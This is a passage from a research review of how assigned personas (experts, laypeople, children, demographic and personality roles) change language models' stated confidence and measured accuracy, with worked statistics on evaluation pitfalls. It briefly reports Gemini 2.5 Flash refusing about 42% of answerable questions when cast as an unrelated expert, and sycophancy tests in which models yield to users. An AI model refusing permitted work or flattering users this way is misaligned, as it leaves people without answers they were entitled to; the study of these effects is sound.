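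The first question is the most natural one to ask, but its answer doesn't distinguish the three cases. The third has a definite right answer, which the evaluator can find by having the model answer the questions in the role and counting how many it gets right. The fourth also has a definite right answer, but the model may drop the role to give it. In that case, a 6 would show that the evaluator can still easily get the ordinary assistant's estimate, which is useful even if it reveals little about the character.

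The comparison would also need controls. Each question needs several wordings, so that the result doesn't depend on any one of them. A role unrelated to ability, such as someone who lives in a blue house, would help too. If that role lowers the estimates as much as the layperson role does, the cause is probably playing any role at all, rather than the layperson's supposed ignorance.

### Race, gender and age

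Xu and colleagues also tested demographic roles. This test is more direct because its prompts address the model as "you" throughout. Each prompt gave the model one of four races, one of three genders and one of four age groups, for 48 possible combinations. The model answered ten questions in the role and, in a separate prompt, estimated how many it could answer correctly.

Llama and Claude were underconfident in every demographic group. Their accuracy changed little between roles, so most of the variation came from their confidence estimates. Both models were less confident when playing women than when playing men or non-binary people, and less confident when playing people aged 18–24 or 55+ than ages in between. GPT-4o's confidence was much closer to its accuracy and nearly uniform across genders, with small differences by race and age.

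The findings on race are inconsistent. The paper's introduction describes the Asian persona as more confident than the others. But in the detailed results, Llama was most underconfident when playing the Asian persona, and Claude when playing the White and Asian personas. The conclusion also lists Asian roles among those that made most models underconfident. The detailed results are the better guide, but the study does not support a firm claim about race.

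These results show that a few words about identity can change a model's stated estimate while its score stays the same. It is still unclear whether the estimate describes the model's ability or that of the person it is playing. If it describes an ordinary 60-year-old woman, it should be low for PhD-level physics, because few people of any age or gender could answer those questions. That could account for low confidence in every demographic role, but it would not justify the differences between groups. A model that gives a lower physics estimate as a woman than as a man with the same description is relying on a stereotype, whether the estimate is about the woman or about the model itself.

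The effect also varies by model. The appendix adds four open models. Of these, Gemma 2 9B and Mixtral 8x7B had larger gaps between confidence and accuracy than Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 90B in every demographic category. All three main models came out within about three months of each other, so GPT-4o's uniform results are not evidence that the effect fades in newer models.

### Praise, criticism and irrelevant text

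Wording can change a model's stated confidence even when it assigns no role. Zhang and colleagues tested this by placing short remarks before the task. Some criticised the model, for example by telling it that its last answer was full of mistakes. Others praised it as a genius or as very reliable at the task. The rest were irrelevant, such as one about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The team tested three versions of each kind of remark on three small open models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3.1-8B) across eight tasks.

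| Text before the task | Mean confidence (0–10) | Correlation with answer probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

Praise, criticism and irrelevant text all raised the models' confidence and weakened its link to the probability the model gave its answer. Criticism raised confidence about as much as irrelevant text did, although it should have lowered it if the models had treated the remarks as information about their ability. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from having extra text in the prompt. Praise raised confidence by only 0.16 points more than irrelevant text did on the ten-point scale, so the content of the praise can account for at most that much of the increase in this comparison.

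Without the irrelevant remarks as a comparison, praise would appear to have made the models 0.38 points more confident, more than twice the difference that remains when they are included. A role description is also extra text, so an experiment that compares it only with an empty prompt can overstate the role's effect in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also told models to make their confidence reflect their answer probabilities, but this changed neither the average confidence nor the correlation by a reliable amount.

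### Personality roles

*Judging with Personality and Confidence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, January 2026) studied roles defined by personality. It used the Big Five, a standard set of traits in psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and react strongly to stress). A high and a low version of each trait gave ten roles, which the study compared with a default that had no personality instructions. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-70B and DeepSeek-v3.

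The model rated how well a text passage answered a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, for about 15,500 pairs of queries and passages. After each judgement, the researchers gave the model its own rating and asked, with the personality instructions still in place, how confident it was from 0 to 100 that the rating was correct. This question was about a particular answer the model had given, so it is clearer whose performance the number describes than when a model is asked what a layperson can do.

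The models' confidence varied systematically with the personality of the role they played. In the high-neuroticism role, they were less confident whether they were right or wrong. In the high-conscientiousness role, they stayed confident when they were right but did not lower their confidence enough when they were wrong. The low-conscientiousness role had the best balance between high confidence in right answers and low confidence in wrong ones, according to the measure Chen and colleagues used.

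Some of these shifts may have occurred simply because the model followed its instructions. The high-neuroticism prompt instructed it to make self-critical or pessimistic remarks and to voice insecurity, while the low-neuroticism prompt instructed it to convey confidence. The low-conscientiousness result is more interesting because that prompt did not mention confidence, although it did instruct the model to be casual and admit to some messiness.

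The measure of balance also has a weakness. It combines average confidence on correct judgements, $\bar{p}_{+}$, with average confidence on incorrect ones, $\bar{p}_{-}$:

$$\mathrm{HMR} = \frac{2\,(1-\bar{p}_{-})\,\bar{p}_{+}}{(1-\bar{p}_{-})+\bar{p}_{+}}$$

A model that is fully confident when right and has no confidence when wrong scores 1. If a model states the same confidence $c$ every time, the formula becomes $2c(1-c)$, so a model that always states 90% scores 0.18 and one that always states 60% scores 0.48, though neither model's confidence helps identify which judgements to trust. A role can therefore raise the score greatly just by making an overconfident model state lower numbers, which a relaxed or careless character might do anyway.

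There is some evidence that the confidence a model reports in these roles is informative. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to predict human relevance ratings from the judgements and confidence figures of all ten roles and the default. On a separate dataset, the classifier did better than the best single personality, and it did worse without the confidence figures. This does not show that the roles made the figures informative, because eleven ratings collected with neutral rewordings of the prompt might also have helped.

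Performance also changed, unlike in the experiment by Xu and colleagues. With a low-agreeableness role, DeepSeek-v3's agreement with human raters on one dataset rose from 0.275 to 0.308, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One reason may be that nearly two thirds of the passages were irrelevant to their queries, so a harsher judge would be right more often, which wouldn't happen with multiple-choice science questions. Even the default condition included a role in one of its two task prompts, which began by telling the model that it was an expert in judging relevance. With that prompt, a model in the high-neuroticism condition was playing both an anxious person and an expert.

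### When self-descriptions change and behaviour does not

If a role changed a model's view of itself, its behaviour should change as well as its statements. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared what models said about their personality traits with how they behaved. They gave 12 instruction-tuned models standard personality questionnaires and then tasks adapted from psychology experiments. The models ranged from Qwen2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.1 405B, and included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model did every task 27 times, under different system prompts and settings for randomness.

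Models prompted with an agreeable persona described themselves as much more agreeable (estimated effect 3.95). To see whether they also behaved more agreeably, the researchers tested sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's opinion. A model answered a moral dilemma, then answered it again after a user had expressed the opposite view. The persona had almost no effect on how often the model gave in (0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero).

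Self-description was also weakly linked to behaviour when models had ordinary system prompts instead of assigned personas. Only about 24% of the relationships between a model's questionnaire answers and its behaviour were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that studies of people would predict, compared with 50% expected by chance. One task was close to a test of self-assessed ability. Models answered factual questions, half of them involving invented names, then stated their confidence and later reviewed it. On this task, as on the others, self-reported traits predicted behaviour in the expected direction about as often as chance would.

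Han and colleagues take this result to mean that self-reports are mostly a matter of language, with little connection to what a model does. But another reading is possible, because they compared the models with patterns from human psychology. At the usual 5% threshold, about one relationship in twenty would be significant by chance, so 24% being significant suggests that some self-reports do predict behaviour, in ways that don't match the human pattern. The sycophancy result is harder to explain this way, because there the researchers changed the self-description directly and the behaviour stayed the same.

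The study is only indirect evidence about confidence, because agreeableness is not ability. It does show that what a model says about itself can change a lot while related behaviour stays the same, and a low estimate from a "layperson" could be a change of this kind. Traits matched behaviour better in some of the largest models. In Qwen3 235B, 82% of the relationships ran in the expected direction, the only result clearly better than chance. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%, but chance could explain both. If the link does strengthen with capability, these results from models of 2025 and earlier may understate how much an assigned trait affects the behaviour of models of late 2026.

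## Does an expert role improve performance?

An expert role tends to raise the confidence a model states. On questions with a checkable answer, it usually doesn't raise accuracy by as much, so the extra confidence is usually unjustified. In most large tests, the role changed accuracy by no more than about two percentage points, though some small models lost more. Longer written answers tend to become more detailed, but also less clear and less likely to follow the user's formatting instructions.

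### The best of 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) ran the first very large test in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*. They collected 162 roles, including 112 occupations. Most of the rest were relationships, such as mother or friend. The test used 2,410 multiple-choice questions from 26 MMLU subjects. A 2024 revision covers nine open models from four families: FLAN-T5, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5.

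No role statistically significantly improved the score over a prompt without one. Most roles had no detectable effect, and some lowered the score. Matching the role to the subject, such as telling the model to act as a lawyer for law questions, raised the score by about 0.4 points compared with a mismatched role.

The researchers could only choose the best role for each question after seeing which roles had led to the right answer. Choosing this way raised accuracy significantly, but it would produce a gain even if roles did nothing.

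Suppose a model always gets 70 of 100 questions right and always misses 10, whatever its role, and has an even chance of getting each of the other 20 right. It will score about 80 in every role. With 162 roles, at least one will almost certainly be right on each of those 20 questions, so picking the best role for each question after seeing the results gives a score of 90. The ten extra points come from chance and not from any role, so nobody could gain them on new questions by choosing roles.

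Zheng and colleagues tested ways to pick the right role for a question in advance. They chose the role whose prompt was most similar to the question, and they trained classifiers to predict a good role from the question's text. Most of these methods did barely better than picking a role at random, and for the Qwen model they did worse. If some roles do help with particular questions, these methods could not identify them.

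### Matched and mismatched experts

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all published advice to give models a role. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested this advice on six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3-mini, o4-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a part of GPQA on which people with PhDs in the field score about 65%. They also used 300 engineering, law and chemistry questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question.

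Each model answered every question 25 times under each prompt. Models often give different answers to the same hard question. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that a model may get such a question right only a few times in 25 or 30 attempts.

On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably improved any model's score, whether the expert's field matched the question, was close to it (a mathematician answering physics) or was unrelated (an economist answering physics). Experts in the wrong field sometimes lowered the score. On MMLU-Pro, five of the six models gained nothing from expert roles.

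The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved on MMLU-Pro with all five expert roles tested. The engineering expert role raised its score by 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 3.3 to 14.8). Basil and colleagues suspect this is a quirk of that model, since Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. Expertise is also unlikely to explain the improvement, because the questions covered only three subjects, so at least two of the five experts had a field that matched none of them.

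When Gemini 2.5 Flash played an expert in an unrelated field, it often refused to answer because the role lacked the relevant expertise. It refused in an average of 10.56 of the 25 attempts at each question, or 42%. If a scorer counts refusals as errors, the model can't score above 58% in that role, even if every answer it gives is correct.

Every condition in this study, including the baseline, used a system prompt that described the model as "a very intelligent assistant". The study therefore measures what an expert role adds to an already flattering one, and the gain over a neutral prompt might be different.

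### How much of a difference could be chance?

With 198 questions, luck alone can move a score by several points. If a model answers $n$ questions once each and its true accuracy is $p$, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{198}} \approx 0.036.$$

On a test of 198 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points, and its 95% interval extends about 7 points either way. If two prompts are each tested on their own 198 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points, because both scores contain error. A role would then have to add nearly ten points for the gain to be clearly distinguishable from chance.

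Using the same questions for both prompts narrows this, because a hard question is usually hard under both. Only the questions whose result changes then contribute to the difference. If a role corrects $b$ answers and spoils $c$, the gain is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c) - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}.$$

Suppose an expert role corrects 12 of the 198 answers and makes 8 correct answers wrong. The score rises by 2.0 points, with a standard error of 2.3. This standard error is less than half that of the unpaired comparison but still larger than the gain.

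Repeating each question, as Basil and colleagues did, reduces the error from random variation in a model's answers, but not the error from the choice of questions. If a model had an even chance on every question, 25 runs through all 198 would bring the standard error down to 0.7 points. But if it always got the same half right and the other half wrong, repetition wouldn't reduce the error, and its score on a fresh set of 198 questions could still differ by several points. Adding questions reduces the error in both cases. In a paired comparison where one answer in ten changes between right and wrong, an evaluator needs about 3,800 questions for a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus one point.

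*Scientific Agents* (Kassis, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, the newest model in any of the studies described here. The study compared the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" with long profiles of scientific professions, which cover a field's methods, tools and common mistakes. On 4,488 questions from nine science tests, the profile matching the question's field changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points, with a 95% interval from −1.5 to +0.2. A profile from an unrelated field did about as well. Kassis works for K-Dense, the company that made the profiles, so this result runs against the author's commercial interest.

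Kassis also repeated part of the test on the same 280 questions. The profile's advantage was 1.8 points in one run, zero in another and 0.4 in a third, so someone who had run only the first could have reported a small benefit.

### Names and favourite colours

A test with many more tasks gives a somewhat better picture of expert roles. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, gave nine open models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in total. They proposed three standards for how roles should affect a model:

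- An expert in the subject should do at least as well as the model with no role.
- Details that have nothing to do with the task, such as a name, should make no difference.
- Relevant details, such as level of education, should change performance in the expected direction.

Models usually met the first standard, which requires an expert role to improve performance or have no significant effect. They met it in 78% to 100% of tasks, depending on the model and the kind of expert. These figures include tasks where the role had no detectable effect, so they are not rates of improvement. Llama-3.1-70B had one of the best results, and its score rose significantly in 37% of tasks when it played an expert in a fairly specific field. Playing a very specialised expert lowered Gemma-2-27B's score in 22% of tasks and raised it in half as many.

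The expert roles that helped most were written for each question. Another model read the question and named a suitable field, which could be as narrow as "properties of the ceiling function". Each step from a broad field to a narrower one added about 0.8 points. A role this specific may also work as a hint, since it identifies the part of mathematics the question is about. Expert roles assigned to a whole task, which reveal less about each question, had a positive but non-significant average effect.

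Irrelevant details lowered scores more than expected. The researchers told models that they had one of 12 names or one of six favourite colours, and in the worst cases scores fell by almost 30 points. That figure is the result for the worst name or colour on each task, and choosing the worst role after seeing the results exaggerates the harm, just as choosing the best one exaggerates the benefit.

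If the six colours had no effect and their results were independent, at least one would still show a significant drop by chance in about 14% of tasks. Qwen2.5-3B showed significant colour effects at that rate, but Llama-3.1-70B showed them in 59% of tasks. Names and colours also lowered scores on average across all the models, so selection can't explain the whole effect.

This makes small expert effects harder to interpret. If "your favourite color is green" can change a score, then a change after "you are an expert in biology" may have little to do with biology. A study needs an irrelevant role for comparison, as it does when measuring confidence. Telling models to ignore irrelevant details helped only the two largest models, which have 70 and 72 billion parameters.

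### Recalling facts and writing answers

Studies disagree about expert roles partly because they give models different tasks. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) tested the same models on multiple-choice questions and on open-ended requests. With no role, Qwen2.5-7B got 71.6% of MMLU questions right. A very short expert prompt lowered this to 68.0%, and a long one to 66.3%.

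The open-ended requests came from MT-Bench, which covers eight categories, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 10. Long expert prompts raised scores in writing, role-play, reasoning, science, and extracting information from a text, with the largest gains in extraction (0.65 points) and science (0.60). Scores fell in coding (by 0.65), humanities, and mathematics.

Hu and colleagues explain the split by how models learn. In their view, models learn facts in pre-training, while later training teaches them tone, format and attention to what the user wants. An expert prompt pushes the model towards following instructions, which improves its style but interferes with recall.

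This account fits Qwen2.5-7B better than the other models. Mistral-7B got worse in all eight MT-Bench categories when it played a matching expert, including writing and extraction, and its average fell from 8.74 to 7.16. The gains for Qwen2.5-7B are also uncertain. In the paper's full results table, its extraction score rose by only 0.20 points, well within the reported margin of error.

The researchers then built PRISM, a system that uses expert behaviour only where it seems to help. The model writes its own practice questions and answers each one with and without an expert role. It then compares the two answers twice, in opposite orders, and the expert answer wins only if the model picks it both times. The system uses these results to train a small add-on that imitates the winning answers, and a switch that controls when the add-on is active.

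For Qwen2.5-7B, the switch activated the add-on for only about 6% of MMLU questions but for 73% to 78% of requests in safety tests. The model's overall score rose from 71.8 to 73.5, and its MMLU score did not change. When it always used an expert prompt, its overall score was 72.2. Zheng and colleagues had failed to predict which of 162 roles would help with a given question, but predicting which kinds of task benefit from expert behaviour seems easier.

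Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini write longer answers to 1,140 open-ended questions, and Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers on six five-point scales. With a carefully chosen expert role, the score for depth rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and the score for clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. The average over all six scales hardly changed (4.39 against 4.38). The role helped slightly when users wanted advice, where an expert's caution is useful, for example to someone with chest pain. It made explanations of concepts worse, such as how interest rates affect inflation, where that caution gets in the way of a simple account.

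Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, found a larger drop in performance in newer models. They took requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned a role, and made a matching version of each without the role. Both versions included the same strict requirements, such as using no commas or writing exactly eight sentences. A program checked whether the model had met them, so this result does not depend on a model's subjective judgment.

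| Model | Change in expert depth | Change in following strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | −20.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | −29.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −17.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | −28.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.0 | −30.1 |

The changes are in percentage points of each scale. Compliance fell in all eight models, while the gain in depth ranged from nothing in Claude Sonnet 4.6 to almost 20 points in the Qwen models. Both effects remained after Ji and colleagues adjusted for the greater length of answers written in a role. These answers also contained more unsupported details, such as invented statistics and institutions, but only because they were longer, and the difference disappeared after the same adjustment.

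### Why the same question gets different answers

Studies also disagree about MMLU itself, which task type can't explain. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, found that an expert role raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU by 1.5 points and on a corrected version of the test by 1.8. The much smaller Qwen3-4B lost 0.2 points on each. The researchers suggest that a role helps only if the model has a good grasp of what that expert knows. Qwen3-32B's gain disappeared when they wrote the role prompt in Chinese, although the model had seen a great deal of Chinese in training.

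Model size does not consistently predict how roles affect performance. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, more roles hurt the performance of Llama-3-70B than that of the smaller Llama-3 model, while Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B were both insensitive to all 162 roles.

Whether the model reasons before answering may matter more than the role. *ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) tested prompts on ten multiple-choice datasets. In eight models running without built-in reasoning, telling the model to think step by step as a reliability engineer raised accuracy by 4.25 points over asking for the answer alone, and telling it to think step by step with no role raised accuracy by 4.41 points. Someone who compared only the engineer prompt with the answer-only prompt would have credited the role with a gain that came from the reasoning. In four models with built-in reasoning switched on, the engineer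 prompt changed accuracy by no more than 0.51 points.

| Study | Model | Expert role compared with | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | No role | −3.6 (short prompt), −5.3 (long prompt) |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | No role | −0.2 |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | No role | +1.5 |
| Kassis | Gemini 3.8 Flash | "Helpful assistant" | −0.6 |
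| Preet and colleagues | Eight models without reasoning | The same step-by-step prompt with no role | −0.2 |

Prompt length has no consistent effect either. Longer expert prompts lowered Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU scores more than shorter ones did, but Zhuang and colleagues found that more detailed role descriptions lowered Qwen3-4B's scores less. In college physics, for example, a simple role lowered the score by seven points, while a detailed one didn't lower it at all. However, they had picked subjects where the simple role did especially badly, so almost any new prompt would probably have looked better.

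Long prompts can also use up tokens that a model needs for its task. Kassis gave Gemini 3.8 Flash 60 bioinformatics problems to solve with software tools, under limits on time and tokens. It solved 56.7% as a plain assistant and 46.7% with a long bioinformatician profile. The program sent the profile again at every step, which used up tokens, and 88 of 180 attempts with the profile hit a limit, compared with 61 without it. In the first run, attempts that finished had almost the same success rate with and without the profile, about 88%. The profile seems to have left the model fewer tokens for solving the problems, and there is no clear sign that it made the model worse at bioinformatics.

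The way failed requests are scored can create much larger differences than the role does. On one of Kassis's tests, the provider's servers returned no answer to 27.9% of requests with the short assistant prompt, but to only 1.2% of those with the long profile. Counting these failures as errors would give the profile a 17.6-point advantage, but after retries the advantage was 0.8 points. Long prompts about unrelated subjects prevented the failures just as well.

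Hu and colleagues' results for Llama-3.1-8B probably have a similar flaw. A matching expert role lowered the model's score on the social science part of MMLU from 77.3% to 21.8%. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, so the role probably made the model answer in a form that the scorer could not read, or stopped it from answering.

The largest reported gain may be a result of how answers were scored. *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements of up to 44 points in tests of 20 models on seven benchmarks. The 44-point gain came from Gemma 3 12B, whose score on algebra problems with five options rose from 23% to 67%. But 23% is close to the 20% expected from guessing, and the same model solved 85% of another set of mathematical word problems without a role. The scorer took the first text in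 the reply that looked like an answer, such as a capital letter from A to E. It may have picked up stray letters in replies given without a role, and found the real answers more often when the role changed the layout of the replies.

Khan and colleagues also report that roles beat both ordinary prompts in about two thirds of comparisons. For each open model and benchmark, they tried two roles from a fixed list in three positions and kept the best of the six results. If all six role prompts and the two ordinary prompts were equally good, and their scores varied independently, the best of the eight would be a role prompt 75% of the time. A win rate of two thirds is therefore no evidence that roles help. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using one set of questions to choose the role and another to score it.

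## Does a novice role lower performance?

A novice role can lower a model's scores a great deal, especially when the prompt asks for mistakes. But many strong models still answer far above the level of the child or layperson they play, even though any capable model could in principle play a novice well, since it only has to give worse answers. When their scores do fall, these models often miss different questions than a real novice would.

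### Children and laypeople

*Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 played children aged one to six in 1,296 conversations with a parent. Each conversation contained a false-belief task, which tests whether a child understands that other people can be mistaken. In one task, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is out. The child has to predict where Maxi will look. Three-year-olds often fail, and most children succeed by four and a half. In the other task, a candy box turns out to hold pencils, and the child has to predict what a sister who hasn't seen inside will expect to find.

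Older simulated children generally gave more correct answers, in longer and more complex language. But GPT-4 often got the chocolate question right even as a one-year-old. One simulated one-year-old answered correctly in baby talk, "Cup-cup! Choco!" In another conversation, the model meant to answer wrongly but gave the correct answer, "cupboard". It added a note explaining that a two-year-old would wrongly name the place where the chocolate was last left.

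GPT-4 followed children's development most closely when it first explained, as an expert, how such understanding grows with age. GPT-3.5-turbo did better when the prompt just gave the child's age, or showed about 100 lines of a real child's conversation without the age.

Milička and colleagues did not test the models without a role, so the high scores of the simulated six-year-olds are the nearest thing to a baseline. The accuracy figures also leave out irrelevant answers such as "I don't know", so a simulated child who couldn't follow the conversation did not lower the score for its age.

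Basil and colleagues tested three low-knowledge roles alongside expert roles and compared them with a baseline. The low-knowledge roles were a layperson with no special training, a young child who "sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese. On GPQA Diamond, all three lowered o4-mini's score, and the four-year-old role lowered GPT-4o's. On MMLU-Pro, the layperson and four-year-old roles lowered Gemini 2.0 Flash's score. The layperson prompt did not mention mistakes, so a model can do worse in a role without being asked to.

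In one exception, the young-child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by 9.8 points (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 16.4). Basil and colleagues attribute the increase to a quirk of that model.

### Models told to be bad at mathematics

In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 100 school-level word problems from the GSM8K test, three times under each prompt. In early trials, a single sentence describing a student as above or below average in mathematics had not changed the output. The researchers therefore wrote a detailed profile of a weak middle-school student who makes careless errors, counts on fingers and gets anxious, and explicitly told the model to make realistic mistakes. In a further condition, the model reviewed its answer and revised it to fit the student better.

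| Model | No role | Weak student | Weak student, after revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.0% | 46.3% | 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.6% | 79.3% | 49.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 74.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 76.7% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% |
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 79.3% | 74.0% |
| o1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

In the paper's results, the scores of four of the seven models fell by 12 to 29 points before any revision, although the introduction describes most of the drops as smaller than 5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by 72 points after revision.

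OpenAI's o1 kept its score when playing a weak student, but its reasoning changed. GPT-4o rated how much each model's reasoning differed between the weak and strong student roles, on a scale from 1 to 3. o1 averaged 2.7, higher than GPT-4o itself at 2.5. o1 often wrote down mistakes and then corrected them before its final answer. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to check their work.

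Small changes to the prompt could undo the effect. When the researchers added an example of a weak student getting a problem wrong, Claude's accuracy rose from 74.0% to 93.3%, but Llama 3.1 70B's fell further. When they instead specified the student's race, Claude's accuracy rose to between 88.0% and 89.7% for each of the three groups named. Models also played the weak student less faithfully when the description came after the problem instead of before it.

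### Comparison with real pupils

A drop from 99% to 74% shows that a role has an effect, but not whether the model performs at the level of the person it is playing. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) tested this by giving 11 models 489 multiple-choice questions from US national tests. The models answered with no role and as an average pupil in grade 4, 8 or 12.

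To place models and pupils on one scale, they used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives the probability of a correct answer as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the person or model and $b$ is the difficulty of the question, estimated from the share of pupils who got it right. The average pupil has $\theta = 0$, and the researchers converted each model's $\theta$ into a percentile among pupils. A perfect imitation of an average pupil would land on the 50th percentile. These are some of the results for grade 4:

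| Model | Mathematics, no role | Mathematics, in role | Reading, no role | Reading, in role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6 | 18.5 | 98.2 | 5.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 89.0 | 44.7 | 99.7 | 61.8 |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 99.8 | 75.3 | 99.9 | 24.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 99.6 | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| o3-mini | 98.9 | 98.3 | 99.3 | 99.9 |

With the role, Qwen2.5-7B fell far below the average pupil in reading. On a question that 65% of pupils answer correctly, its percentiles correspond to a 94% chance of success without the role and 27% with it, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. GPT-3.5-turbo came close to the average fourth-grader when given the role, but the same kind of role lowered it to the 12th percentile in grade 8 mathematics. Srivatsa and colleagues found no combination of model and prompt that matched average pupils in both subjects and all three grades.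 LearnLM-1.5-Pro, which Google trained for teaching, was no more reliable than general models.

Newer models have outscored the pupils they play by even more. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, used 71,789 answers that 2,359 Norwegian pupils in grades 4 to 6 had given to questions about short texts. The pupils got 68.7% right. Six models, told to answer as a typical 10- to 11-year-old who "may not always answer correctly", got between 95.6% (the lowest) and 98.5% (Gemini 3.7 Flash) right. GPT-5.4 got 97.4%. Writing the prompt in Norwegian made little difference to the scores of the two models tested that way.

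The study did not test the models without the role. But because no score can exceed 100%, the role could have lowered Gemini 3.7 Flash's score by at most 1.5 points, and the score of the weakest of the six models by at most 4.4.

Balog and Bakken then told two of the models to play a below-average reader who gets about two thirds of the questions right. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's score came within 7.3 points of the pupils' average, but Llama 3.3 70B's score barely changed and stayed almost 28 points above it.

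### The competence paradox

Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models*, use the term "competence paradox" for the problem of making a broadly capable model behave like a learner who knows only part of a subject. They argue that the model can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so its reasoning still reflects knowledge the learner lacks. Their paper is theoretical and does not test this explanation.

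A role such as "an average fifth-grader" also leaves out most details about the learner. Yuan and colleagues want developers to state what the learner knows, which misconceptions cause its errors, and how its knowledge changes with teaching. A good simulation would apply each misconception to every question it affects and answer the others at the learner's normal level.

Detailed instructions don't fully solve the problem. Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026), in *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, studied teachers practising with simulated pupils in grades 1, 3 and 5, each with a written profile of what it knew and misunderstood. They use the term "competence leakage" when the model shows knowledge or skill that the pupil should lack. For example, a simulated pupil might use a subtraction method it hasn't been taught, or notice a misconception that its profile requires it to keep.

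One study analysed 130 conversations in which human reviewers had found at least one departure from the profile. Because it left out conversations without departures, it can't show how often leakage happens overall. Knowledge beyond the profile accounted for 66.9% of departures in a subtraction lesson and 55.4% in a science lesson, both run on GPT-5.3-chat, and for 36.5% in an addition lesson run on GPT-4o. Unwanted insight or learning accounted for another 8% to 12% in each lesson.

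The researchers then returned to moments when GPT-5.3-chat had shown more competence than its profile allowed, and asked it the teacher's question again. In the subtraction lesson, it broke the profile in 61.7% of attempts when it saw only the question, and in 70.0% to 90.0% when it also saw the earlier conversation. In the science lesson, it did so in 21.6% of attempts without the conversation and 33.3% to 47.1% with it. Xu and colleagues suggest that in a conversation, the model's tendency to help the teacher competes with the instruction to keep a misconception.

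The selection of cases could also explain part of this difference. Every case came from a conversation that had already produced a failure, so removing the conversation would probably have lowered the failure rate anyway. The selection may also have favoured the other models, since the cases were chosen for being difficult for GPT-5.3-chat. More capable models generally broke the profile less often, whereas Balog and Bakken found the opposite with their much vaguer role. High reasoning effort made GPT-5.5 slightly better at keeping to the profile on single questions, but worse in conversations.

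### The right score with the wrong mistakes

A model that scores as low as a novice may still imitate one poorly, because it may make different mistakes. For example, a pupil might always subtract the smaller digit from the larger, even when the smaller digit is on top. A model playing that pupil could get the same number of questions right but make its mistakes at random.

| Question | Correct answer | Pupil with the misconception | Simulated pupil with random errors |
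|---|---|---|---|
| 52 − 27 | 25 | 35 | 25 |
| 81 − 46 | 35 | 45 | 35 |
| 68 − 23 | 45 | 45 | 41 |
| 79 − 35 | 44 | 44 | 46 |

The pupil and the simulated pupil each get two of the four questions right, but each misses the two that the other gets right. The pupil's errors follow a rule that a teacher could discover and correct. The simulated pupil's errors would mislead a teacher, because it can do the hard subtractions but fails the easy ones.

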